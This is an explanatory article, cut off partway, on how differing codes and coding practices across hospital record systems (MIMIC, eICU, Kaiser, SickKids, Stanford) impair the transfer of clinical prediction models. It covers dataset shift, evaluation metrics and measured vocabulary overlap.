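# Feature vocabulary mismatch between hospital record systems and its effect on transferring clinical prediction models

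## How hospital records become inputs to a model

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission. Researchers train such models on the electronic health records (EHRs) of past patients whose outcomes they know. Training takes data from many patients and a lot of labour, so a hospital may prefer a model that another institution has already trained. The hospital whose data trained the model is the source hospital, and the hospital that tests or uses it is the target hospital.

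Clinical prediction models often do worse when moved to another hospital, partly because two hospitals can record the same care in different codes. A model's feature vocabulary is the set of distinct codes, names and category values it can take as input. Vocabulary mismatch occurs when two hospitals' records use different codes or values, or use the same ones differently.

### What a record holds

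EHR systems began as administrative tools and were only later used for research, as Shickel, Tighe and colleagues explain in *Deep EHR* (2017). They hold demographic details, diagnoses, physical examinations, sensor readings, laboratory results, drugs and clinicians' free-text notes. The entries that matter most here are diagnoses, laboratory tests, drugs and charted observations, which are readings such as blood pressures and infusion rates that staff or bedside machines enter through the day.

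*The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (2026), a survey, treats a record as a chronological sequence of events, each with a time, a type and a value. For example, a potassium test has a time (06:40), a type (the code for potassium in blood) and a value (4.1). A diagnosis usually has a time and a code but no numeric value.

Five collections of records recur in research on vocabulary mismatch:

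- MIMIC-III covers intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012, with over 60,000 stays.
- MIMIC-IV is a later database from the same hospital.
- eICU holds over 200,000 intensive care stays from many hospitals across the United States, from 2014 and 2015.
- EHRSHOT contains records from Stanford's health system.
- SickKids is the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, and its data describe children.

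The eICU and MIMIC-III databases record the same drug infusion differently. Intensive care staff give nitroglycerin, which widens blood vessels, as a continuous infusion. *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports how each database represents it. In eICU it is the text "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)", where "mcg/min" means micrograms per minute. In MIMIC-III it is item 222056, 30049 or 30121. The first number comes from a record system called Metavision and the other two from CareVue, because the Boston hospital changed systems during the period the database covers. A program that compares the four entries character by character finds no match.

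### Local codes and standard terminologies

Item 222056 is a local code, an identifier that a single hospital or record system created for its own use. Local codes are common. In a draft chapter on medical vocabularies, Anna Ostropolets observes that countries, regions, health systems and single institutions tend to have their own classifications, which are mostly relevant only where people use them. A standard terminology is a code system that many institutions share, and four of these come up often.

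The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) provides codes for diagnoses. National authorities adapt it, so the United States has ICD-10-CM, in which I50.9 means heart failure, and Germany has ICD-10-GM. The codes also change over time. The ICD-10-CM revision that took effect on 1 October 2026 added 190 codes and deleted 30, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*.

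LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) covers laboratory tests and other measurements. The Regenstrief Institute in Indiana created it in 1994, and it now has more than 112,000 concepts, according to Regenstrief Institute's *LOINC version 2.83 enhances global health data exchange* (2026). For instance, code 4024-6 is salicylate in serum. Codes this specific can lead to mismatches between hospitals. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) note in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that two institutions that both use LOINC may pick different codes for clinically equivalent tests.

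RxNorm names the drugs on the American market. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) compiles it by collecting drug names from many suppliers and grouping the synonyms. NLM's *RxNorm Overview* lists five entries for one naproxen tablet, including "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET", that all receive the identifier 198013 and the name "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet". RxNorm also has separate, linked identifiers for the ingredient alone and for the ingredient with its strength, so two hospitals that both use RxNorm could still record the same drug at different levels of detail.

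SNOMED CT is the broadest of the four, with concepts for disorders, findings, procedures and body structures. According to NLM's *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), it is meant to provide a consistent way to index, store, retrieve and aggregate clinical data across specialties and sites. New editions come out monthly.

A code is ambiguous unless its coding system is known. According to *Assessing the Use of German Claims Data Vocabularies for Research*, the code "C03" has five meanings across drugs, anatomic sites, procedures and conditions. Comparing two hospitals' vocabularies therefore requires comparing each code together with its system.

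### OMOP and MEDS

A common data model goes further than a terminology by specifying an agreed table structure as well as an agreed list of concepts. Hospitals convert their records into this form. The main example is OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), which the international research collaborative OHDSI maintains. Ryan (2025), in *OHDSI 2025 year in review*, counted 544 data sources in 54 countries and 974 million unique patient records in OMOP form.

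For each clinical meaning, OMOP's maintainers select one standard concept and link the other codes for that meaning to it. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* (Reich, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The standard concept is SNOMED CT 49436004, and 427.31 in ICD-9-CM, I48.91 in ICD-10-CM and G573000 in the British Read codes all map to it. The standard concept comes from SNOMED CT for most diagnoses, from RxNorm for drugs and largely from LOINC for laboratory tests. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* (Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues, 2026) describes how this brings national codes from the United States, Britain, Korea and China into one vocabulary.

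An OMOP row can hold the same information up to three times, as the source value (whatever the hospital wrote), a source concept (the OMOP identifier for the original code) and a standard concept. Only the standard concept is mandatory. The local number for nitroglycerin, 222056, belongs to no public terminology, so somebody has to link it to the RxNorm concept by hand. OHDSI conventions provide a separate mapping table for such links, and the number itself can stay in the source value field. If nobody writes the link, the standard field receives concept 0, as it does for every other unmapped entry, and a researcher who reads only that field cannot tell the infusion from any other unmapped drug.

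The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is a much simpler format, with one row per measurement that holds a patient identifier, a time, a code and, if there is one, a numeric value. It is meant to let researchers run the same training software at different hospitals, and 21 institutions in 12 countries have adopted it, according to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*. MEDS does not standardise the codes, so two hospitals that both use it can have almost no codes in common. Its documentation tells users to assume that codes are specific to an institution unless someone specifies otherwise. *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of EHR models, explains that even data converted from OMOP can lose their shared codes, because the usual converter uses the code from the source record in preference to the standard one.

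### Count vectors and token sequences

Researchers have to turn a patient's list of events into numbers before a model can use it. The older method is to build a count vector. Researchers fix a list of $V$ codes, choose a time window such as the first 24 hours in intensive care, and give each patient a row of $V$ numbers, where $x_j$ is the number of times code $j$ occurs in that window. Extra columns can hold values, such as the latest potassium result. Software such as MEDS-Tab, covered in *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025), automates this for records in the MEDS format.

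Suppose three patients each receive one nitroglycerin infusion, and their records agree in everything else. One is in eICU and two are in MIMIC-III, on either side of the change of systems. Their count vectors differ in these columns:

| Column | eICU patient | MIMIC-III patient, Metavision | MIMIC-III patient, CareVue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 222056 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
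| 30049 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30121 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of these patients are a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, apart. A fourth patient who received no nitroglycerin has zeros in all four columns and is a distance of 1 from each of them. By this measure, the three patients who had the same treatment are closer to the untreated patient than to one another.

Most newer models keep the order of events and take in a token sequence. Each event becomes a token, a unit of input much like a word in a sentence, and the patient becomes the sequence $(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_T)$ with times $(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_T)$. In the design that Hur and colleagues call code-based embedding, a lookup table $E$ turns every code into a vector of numbers, and a neural network $P$ computes the predicted risk $\hat{y}$ from the vectors:

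$$\mathbf{c}_i = E(c_i), \qquad \hat{y} = P(\mathbf{c}_1, \mathbf{c}_2, \dots, \mathbf{c}_T).$$

The table has one row per code, and training sets the numbers in each row. After training on MIMIC-III, the row for 222056, the code for a nitroglycerin infusion, reflects how patients on that infusion fared in Boston. The table has no row for "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)", another record system's label for the same infusion. A model that has rows only for the codes in its training data is called a fixed-vocabulary model.

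### Dataset shift

Clinical prediction models had trouble transferring between sites even before electronic records existed. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall then found the same problem using data from three sites and attributed it to differences in the conditional probabilities. Lasko and colleagues, who recount this history, attribute every such failure to a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which the model is used.

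Let $x$ be a patient's input, as a count vector or a token sequence, and let $y$ be the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each hospital has a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, which gives the frequency of every combination of record and outcome there. Dataset shift is any difference between the two:

$$P_{\text{source}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{target}}(x, y).$$

The joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and the usual names for the forms of shift depend on which factor changes.

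- Covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The target hospital has older patients, say, but a patient with a given record runs the same risk at either place.
- Label shift: $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. The outcome is more common at the target hospital, but the patients who suffer it have the same kinds of record.
- Concept shift: $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so that the same record goes with a different risk.

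Concept shift can arise without any difference in biology. Lasko and colleagues stress that clinicians order many tests because they already suspect something. The presence of a result therefore carries information, whatever its value. If one hospital measures lactate only in patients who look gravely ill and another measures it in everyone, a lactate entry indicates a higher risk at the first. Most pairs of hospitals differ in all of these ways at once.

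Covariate shift has a well-known remedy, which is to reweight the training patients until they resemble the target hospital's. Write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the penalty that a model $f$ incurs when it predicts $f(x)$ and the outcome is $y$. The average penalty at the target hospital is

$$\sum_{x,y} P_{\text{target}}(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{source}}(x,y)\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}.$$

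The right-hand side requires only the weights and source patients with outcomes. If a certain kind of patient makes up twice the share at the target hospital as at the source hospital, each such patient in the training data counts double.

The equation holds only if $P_{\text{source}}(x) > 0$ wherever $P_{\text{target}}(x) > 0$, and vocabulary mismatch breaks that condition. With MIMIC-III as the source and eICU as the target, every record that contains "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)" has probability zero at the source. Its weight would require dividing by zero, and no training patient has such a record. If 30% of target patients have at least one code that never occurs at the source, the weights average 0.7 over the source patients instead of 1. The missing 0.3 is the share of target patients whom no training patient can represent. For MIMIC-III and eICU, that share must be close to 1, since Hur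 and colleagues describe their code structures as completely different.

The correction for label shift also fails. It weights patients by $P_{\text{target}}(y)/P_{\text{source}}(y)$ and assumes that $P(x \mid y)$ is the same at both hospitals, which is impossible if a code occurs at only one of them. Concept shift is itself undefined for records containing a code that only the target hospital uses, because $P_{\text{source}}(y \mid x)$ is undefined where $P_{\text{source}}(x)$ is zero.

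The zero probability comes from the difference in codes, since patients in Boston did receive nitroglycerin. If a function $g$ maps both hospitals' codes to shared concepts, $P_{\text{source}}(g(x))$ can be positive, and reweighting becomes possible. Lasko and colleagues count differing variable definitions among the causes that an experimenter can control, unlike differences in disease or clinical practice. But no mapping can supply an observation that one of the hospitals never records. And if both hospitals use the same code for different things, no probability is zero, so a check for unknown codes won't detect the problem.

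### AUROC and calibration

Researchers mostly judge a transferred model by two properties. The first is how well it ranks patients. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(f(x^{+}) > f(x^{-})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(x^{+}) = f(x^{-})\big),$$

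where $x^{+}$ is a patient with the outcome and $x^{-}$ a patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.80 the model orders 80 of 100 such pairs correctly.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. For a perfectly calibrated model, $P(y = 1 \mid f(x) = p) = p$ for every risk $p$ that it predicts, so about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every predicted risk does not change the AUROC, but a ward that treats everyone above 20% would then miss many of the patients it meant to treat.

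Under pure label shift the AUROC does not change either, because it depends only on how predictions are distributed among patients with the outcome and among those without it. Calibration does get worse, but a single multiplier can correct it. If a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have the outcome is used where 5% do, multiplying the odds of each prediction by $(0.05/0.95)/(0.10/0.90)$, about 0.47, restores calibration, and a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 11%. Unknown codes change some patients' predictions a great deal and others' not at all, so they can worsen the ranking as well as the calibration, and no single multiplier for the whole hospital can correct this.

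## Why two hospitals' vocabularies differ

Nitroglycerin has different labels in eICU and MIMIC-III because each record system assigns its own names and numbers. Vocabularies may also differ because staff at one hospital code a condition in more detail than staff at another, or because one hospital records events that another leaves out. The same code can have different meanings at different hospitals. Local protocols also contribute to the differences because they determine which tests patients get.

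### Different codes for the same concept

Standard terminologies exist to prevent this, but hospitals have adopted them unevenly. In *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data*, Zhou, Tong and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct codes at seven health systems, six in the United States and one in Bordeaux. They first converted diagnoses and procedures to standard groups, drugs to RxNorm ingredients and laboratory tests to LOINC where possible. This left 50,738 distinct codes, of which 34,940 (69%) were local.

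The share of local codes was zero at Mass General Brigham and Boston Children's Hospital, 27% at Duke, 37% in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) system, 47% at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), 60% in MIMIC-IV and 78% in Bordeaux. Much of the difference comes from laboratory tests. The two systems with no local codes have a LOINC code for every test, while the other five label their tests mostly with local codes. The seven counts of local codes add up to 34,940, the number of distinct local codes, so no local code occurs at more than one system. If two systems record the same potassium test under local codes, comparing the codes will not match the tests.

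The 69% overstates the problem in one respect, because Zhou and colleagues count Bordeaux's procedure codes as local even though they come from CCAM, a national French classification with 5,246 codes that other French hospitals also use. The figure is also a share of distinct codes, so rarely used codes count as much as common ones. The share of a patient's events that have local codes could be much higher or lower.

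### Different levels of detail

Hospitals that use the same terminology can still choose codes that differ in how specific they are. Shi, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this at two regions of Kaiser Permanente, an American organisation that both insures and treats patients, in *Statistical methods to harmonize electronic health record data across healthcare systems*. Kaiser Permanente Washington (KPWA) and Kaiser Permanente Northwest (KPNW), in Oregon, supply data to Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug safety monitoring network, and had already converted their records to its common data model.

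The study covered patients with diabetes aged 50 and over from 2011 to 2022, 74,475 at KPWA and 64,231 at KPNW. The two groups were very similar, with a mean age of 62.8, 49% women and 7% with heart failure at both sites. Large differences in the codes are therefore less likely to have come from differences between the patients.

Staff used 53,004 distinct codes at KPWA and 49,761 at KPNW. Of the 65,935 codes used at either site, 36,830 (56%) occurred at both. Shi and colleagues then compared how often each site used each code per year of patient follow-up, adjusting for age, sex, insulin use and other illnesses, and found that the frequency of 13% of the codes differed significantly. KPWA used 4,086 codes more than five times as often as KPNW did, and KPNW used 2,744 codes more than five times as often as KPWA did.

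Differences remained after the researchers sorted related codes into 2,523 groups, one for each condition. They ran two statistical tests on every group. The burden test, which detects groups that one site uses more overall, showed differences in 33% of them. The sequence kernel association test (SKAT), which also detects groups in which each site prefers different codes, showed differences in 39%.

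Cataracts are an example of the pattern that only SKAT is designed to detect. The two sites used the cataract group about equally often, with a frequency ratio of 1.03, but they used different codes within it. The ratio for a single code is

$$r = \frac{(n_{\text{KPWA}} + 10)/T_{\text{KPWA}}}{(n_{\text{KPNW}} + 10)/T_{\text{KPNW}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times a site used the code and $T$ is its total patient-years of follow-up. Adding 10 to each count prevents extreme ratios for rare codes.

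| ICD-10-CM code | Description | Uses at KPWA | Uses at KPNW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H26.9 | Unspecified cataract | 16,704 | 15,786 | 0.99 |
| H26.40 | Unspecified secondary cataract | 561 | 1,144 | 0.46 |
| H26.493 | Other secondary cataract, both eyes | 3,952 | 636 | 5.76 |
| Z98.41 | Cataract extraction status, right eye | 3,950 | 199 | 17.79 |
| Z96.1 | Presence of intraocular lens | 35,888 | 44,526 | 0.76 |

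A secondary cataract is clouding that develops after cataract surgery. KPWA's records usually specify its type and the eye, while KPNW's more often use the unspecified code. A model trained at KPWA could also learn from thousands of entries for Z98.41, the code for past cataract removal from the right eye, but that code rarely appears at KPNW.

Billing probably explains the difference. Outside providers often use specific codes to get paid, whereas an organisation that treats its own members has less need for them. KPWA insures people over a much larger area than KPNW and relies more on outside providers, who generated 47% of its ophthalmology codes, compared with 0.5% at KPNW.

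Shi and colleagues also built a statistical mapping from KPWA's codes to KPNW's. They gave each code a vector based on which other codes occur alongside it in patients' records, rotated one site's vectors to line up with the other's, and linked each KPWA code to its nearest KPNW neighbours within the same clinical category. To check the mapping, they trained a classifier to identify a patient's site from their cataract codes. Its AUROC fell from 0.715 before mapping to 0.586 after, where 0.5 would mean it could not tell the sites apart.

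That check cannot show that the links are correct. Mapping every cataract code to a single code would also bring the classifier close to 0.5, because the sites use cataract codes about equally often overall. When the mapping kept only the best match, it linked KPWA's extraction codes for the right eye, the left eye and an unspecified eye all to KPNW's code for the right eye. The mapping can also erase real differences in care, such as a specialty clinic that only one site has.

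### Events that only one hospital records

Some codes have no counterpart at the other hospital because nobody there records the event. Gronsbell, Panickan and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pipeline for Harmonizing Electronic Health Record Data for Translational Research*, grouped diagnoses into PheCodes (clinical categories of ICD codes) and procedures into the categories of the Clinical Classification Software (CCS), then counted the distinct codes at five health systems. Grouping removes most differences in detail, so a missing diagnosis group reflects more than a hospital's preference for a neighbouring code.

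| Health system | Diagnosis groups (PheCode) | Procedure groups (CCS) | Drugs (RxNorm) | Laboratory tests (LOINC) | Local codes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | 1,772 | 243 | 1,235 | 6,370 | 0 | 9,620 |
| Veterans Affairs | 1,776 | 224 | 1,257 | 1,034 | 2,673 | 6,964 |
| Boston Children's Hospital | 1,543 | 209 | 1,509 | 1,942 | 0 | 5,203 |
| UPMC | 1,841 | 245 | 1,987 | 5,833 | 8,080 | 17,986 |
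| MIMIC-IV | 637 | 129 | 959 | 0 | 2,894 | 4,619 |
| Distinct codes across all five | 1,869 | 248 | 4,103 | 11,198 | 13,366 | 30,784 |
| Average number of systems per code | 4.05 | 4.23 | 1.69 | 1.36 | 1.02 | 1.44 |

The last row is the sum of the five systems' counts divided by the number of distinct codes. A typical diagnosis or procedure group occurs at four of the five systems, but at least 7,217 of the 11,198 LOINC laboratory codes (64%) occur at only one. Some of these codes represent tests that the other systems never record, and others are different codes for equivalent tests. MIMIC-IV's LOINC count is zero because its laboratory codes are in the local column.

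MIMIC-IV has only 637 of the 1,869 diagnosis groups, perhaps because its patients were in intensive care or the emergency department, where many conditions seldom come up. Some of the missing groups may be rare in the data rather than absent, since Zhou and colleagues report the same 637 groups after dropping codes that occur alongside others fewer than ten times. The number of patients seems to matter less than one might expect. UPMC's data cover 95,000 people, all with dementia or multiple sclerosis, and have more diagnosis groups than the VA's data on 12.6 million.

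A record system can also miss care that the patient received. Doctors routinely use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, in diabetes care. All patients in the Kaiser study had diabetes, but HbA1c was missing for 42% of patients at KPWA and 5% at KPNW. Body mass index was missing for 51% and 22%. KPWA's system does not capture an HbA1c result if an outside clinic ordered the test. A model could therefore treat a KPWA patient with no recorded HbA1c as untested when the result may be in another organisation's records.

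### The same code with a different meaning

Two hospitals can use the same codes to mean different things. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) compared 59,298 admissions at SickKids in Toronto with 24,639 at Stanford's children's hospital. The admissions took place between June 2018 and August 2022, and the patients were 28 days to 17 years old.

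The researchers chose seven conditions that a laboratory result can define, such as low platelets, which is a platelet count below a threshold. For each admission they checked whether a laboratory result met the definition and, separately, whether anyone had entered a diagnosis code for the condition. The laboratory columns below use the same thresholds at both hospitals and include every case that is mild or worse.

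| Condition | Laboratory result, SickKids | Laboratory result, Stanford | Diagnosis code, SickKids | Diagnosis code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.6% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 5.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low blood sugar | 6.5% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Low sodium | 10.4% | 22.9% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Low neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) | 8.2% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
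| Anaemia | 35.8% | 46.4% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Low platelets | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |

The laboratory results differ by a factor of about two at most, but the diagnosis codes differ far more. After adjustment for age group, the odds that an admission had the code were higher at Stanford than at SickKids for every condition, with odds ratios from 2.2 for low neutrophils to 18.4 for high potassium. For every 100 admissions with low platelets, SickKids had about 3 with the code and Stanford had 55.

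This changes what a model can infer from a missing code. If every child with the code for low platelets had low platelets, then 11.6% of the SickKids admissions without the code also had low platelets, compared with 11.9% of all admissions there, so a missing code is almost uninformative. At Stanford, the same calculation gives 7.6% compared with 15.6%, so a missing code roughly halves the probability of low platelets.

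Coding habits also vary within a hospital. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results also had more codes, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 depending on the condition. At SickKids, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.36. A model trained at SickKids could learn to use differences in how often wards enter codes as if they were differences in illness.

Reference ranges, which define the results that a laboratory considers normal, cause a similar problem. Software that prepares records for a model often converts each result to "low", "normal" or "high" using the hospital's own range. SickKids and Stanford have different ranges for platelets and potassium, so the same platelet count could be normal at one hospital and abnormal at the other. By each hospital's own range, 9.2% of SickKids admissions and 6.5% of Stanford admissions had high potassium. With the same threshold for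 both, the rates were 5.7% at SickKids and 7.5% at Stanford.

Differences in units can have an even larger effect. American laboratories usually report glucose in milligrams per decilitre and Canadian ones in millimoles per litre, which makes the American number about 18 times larger. A child's normal reading of 4.9 in Toronto would be about 88 in California. If both results reached a model under one code without conversion, the model would treat the Toronto child's blood sugar as dangerously low. Guo and colleagues converted the units before comparing results. The pipeline that Gronsbell and colleagues describe handles laboratory codes but not their values, because converting units requires people who know each hospital's data.

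The study is a limited measure of coding habits because it covers only seven conditions and compares hospitals in different countries whose databases store diagnoses differently. Some of the gap could come from how each hospital extracted its data rather than from what clinicians entered. Either source of the gap would affect a transferred model in the same way, because the model receives the extracted data.

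### Which tests clinicians order, and when

Lasko and colleagues point out that a laboratory code is informative in itself because clinicians order many tests when they suspect a problem. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied orders for 272 kinds of laboratory test among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests (86%), the presence of an order was significantly associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

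Doctors rarely order a white blood cell count in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the rate for patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm (93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones). For 22 tests, however, many of them typical of routine check-ups, patients with an order were more likely to survive than those without one.

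Lee, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department*, measured how well test orders predict patients' outcomes without the test results. They studied 9,491 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with a fever, 4.6% of whom died or went to intensive care. One model received only the list of tests clinicians had ordered, and another also received whether each result was normal, abnormal or not yet reported. A third prediction came from the Modified Early Warning Score, which clinicians use to judge how ill a patient is.

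| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Modified Early Warning Score | 0.68 |
| Orders only | 0.80 |
| Orders and results | 0.88 |

Orders alone therefore account for 0.30 of the best model's 0.38 gain over chance. The most informative orders were for cardiac troponin I, creatine kinase and creatine kinase-MB, which doctors request when they suspect damage to the heart or other muscle. The model might have gained more from the results if it had received exact numbers instead of three categories.

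A much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals. The inputs were basic patient and admission details and the first day's charges, which list the tests, drugs and procedures that clinicians ordered but not their results. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records from the first 24 hours. The comparison is rough because the published model used different patients, from two hospitals.

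Some numbers show how much the meaning of a lactate order can depend on local protocol. Suppose 10% of patients at each of two hospitals are severely ill. Hospital A orders a lactate test for 80% of them and for 10% of the other patients. Hospital B's protocol requires the test for anyone with a fever, which covers 95% of the severely ill and 60% of the others. The probability that a patient with a lactate order is severely ill is

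$$\text{A: } \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 0.47, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.60} \approx 0.15.$$

A model trained at A would greatly overestimate the risk for a patient at B with this order, even though both hospitals use the same code and have equally ill patients. Real hospitals differ in how much they test. SickKids ran fewer tests per inpatient day than Stanford for all seven conditions that Guo and colleagues studied.

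Protocols also affect when an entry appears. Agniel and colleagues mention the time a clinician needs to enter an order, whether a test is available on evenings and weekends, and how automated the laboratory is. At a hospital that draws blood from every inpatient at 4 am, a test at that hour would not be a sign of concern about the patient.

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that researchers cannot, in general, separate illness from local practice, however many hospitals they compare. Suppose that patients whose records look the same to a model die at different rates at two hospitals. The disease may behave differently at the two, or it may behave identically while the matching records come from different mixtures of patients. Shahin and colleagues show that for any explanation of the second kind, there is one of the first kind that produces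 exactly the same data. In their worked example, outcome rates differ by 9.6 percentage points between sites where the disease works in the same way.

Without a test that every patient receives, a hospital generally cannot tell from records alone how much of a code's predictive value comes from illness, which might transfer to another hospital, and how much comes from local practice, which might not. Finding the same predictive value at both hospitals does not resolve this, because differences in biology and patient mix can cancel out. A test given to every patient can help because clinicians' suspicions then don't affect who has a result. Even then, it works only under certain conditions, such as the test capturing all the physiology relevant to the outcome and every site using the same assay.

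### Changes within one hospital

All of these differences can also arise between two periods at the same hospital. American hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015. The Kaiser patients' records contain 11,950 distinct ICD-9 codes and 36,538 ICD-10 codes. A fixed-vocabulary model trained on diagnoses from 2014 would have had no entry for any diagnosis from 2016. Shi and colleagues compared ICD-10 codes between consecutive years and found more differences than usual between 2016 and 2017, which they suggest was a delayed effect of the switch. They found another increase between 2019 and 2020, when COVID-19 changed how patients used care.

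New software can have the same effect as a new terminology. When the Boston hospital changed record systems, nitroglycerin got a new number. A change of rules can matter even if the codes stay the same. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines, gives the example of nurses who make no entry when a routine check finds nothing wrong. A missing entry is then a sign of good health, but it stops being one if the hospital starts to require a ticked box for every check. Payment rules can also change what a code means. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression diagnoses.

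### Which causes a count of shared codes detects

Counting the distinct codes that two hospitals share is the simplest way to compare their vocabularies, but it misses differences in how often staff use each code. Of the 18 cataract codes that Shi and colleagues list, 16 occur at both Kaiser sites, but the sites differ by up to 18-fold in how often staff use them.

| Cause | Measured example | Does it show up in a count of shared codes? |
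|---|---|---|
| Different codes for the same concept | 69% of the codes at seven systems are local (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes |
| Different levels of detail | Cataract extraction codes for the right and left eye are 17 to 18 times as frequent at KPWA (Shi and colleagues) | Only if one hospital never uses the code |
| Events that only one hospital records | MIMIC-IV has 637 of 1,869 diagnosis groups (Gronsbell and colleagues) | Yes, unless the other hospital records the event occasionally, as with HbA1c at KPWA |
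| The same code with a different meaning | Low platelets: 3 codes per 100 affected admissions at SickKids and 55 at Stanford (Guo and colleagues) | No |
| Different protocols for ordering tests | Orders alone predict death or intensive care with an AUROC of 0.80 (Lee and colleagues) | Only if one hospital never orders the test |

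## Measuring the overlap between two vocabularies

To count shared codes, researchers list the distinct values in each hospital's records and compare the two lists. The result depends on which records they include, what they treat as one value, and whether they weight codes by how often they appear. Two careful analysts can therefore report very different overlaps for the same pair of hospitals.

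### Making the two lists

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the patients, the period and the part of the record that the model will use, such as the first 24 hours in intensive care.
2. For each column at each hospital, list the distinct values and count the events that have each one. Keep the name of the coding system with every code.
3. Normalise the values. Put all text in one case, strip stray spaces, write ICD codes either all with the dot or all without it, and move units out of names into a column of their own.
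4. Intersect the two lists for each column.
5. Report the results separately for diagnoses, laboratory tests, drugs and charted observations.

MIMIC-IV's emergency records show how much step 3 can matter. *Emergency Department Decision Support using Clinical Pseudo-notes* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one patient's diagnoses, which include 78959 ("other ascites", a build-up of fluid in the abdomen) and 5715 ("cirrhosis of liver nos"). Clinicians usually write these ICD-9 codes as 789.59 and 571.5, so a hospital that keeps the dots would appear to share neither code with MIMIC-IV. Diagnosis titles are harder to match, because no routine clean-up turns "oth sequela, chr liv dis" into "Other sequelae of chronic liver disease".

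A comparison of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV should either leave out the ICD-10 codes or convert them to ICD-9, because only MIMIC-IV has them. According to *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), a benchmark for assigning diagnosis codes, MIMIC-IV has 11,311 distinct ICD-9 codes and 26,096 ICD-10 codes, while MIMIC-III has 8,922 codes, all ICD-9.

Reporting overlap separately for each kind of code prevents a large group of codes from obscuring the overlap in a small one. In the counts by Gronsbell and colleagues, the average overlap is low mostly because of laboratory tests and local codes, while diagnosis groups overlap much more.

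Researchers also have to decide what counts as one code. In MIMIC-III, item 229, "INV Line#1 [Site]", records where staff have inserted a line into the patient. The site is a separate text entry, such as "PA line" (a line in the pulmonary artery), "Lumbar Drain" or "Dialysis Line". *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks* (Naumann, 2018) treats each pairing of an item with a text entry as a separate code, because the text changes the clinical meaning.

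The choice of unit can change the size of a vocabulary several times over. In *PORTER*, a study of a model that takes in text descriptions of events, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) counted 15,516 distinct clinical concepts in SickKids records that they had converted to OMOP. Adding details such as a drug's route produced 19,686 event descriptions. The fixed-vocabulary model in the same study also splits numeric results into ten ranges, each with its own token. Its lookup table holds 75.5 million numbers at 768 per row, so it has about 98,000 rows. With finer units, an event must have more in common with past events before a program finds a match.

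### The Jaccard index and coverage

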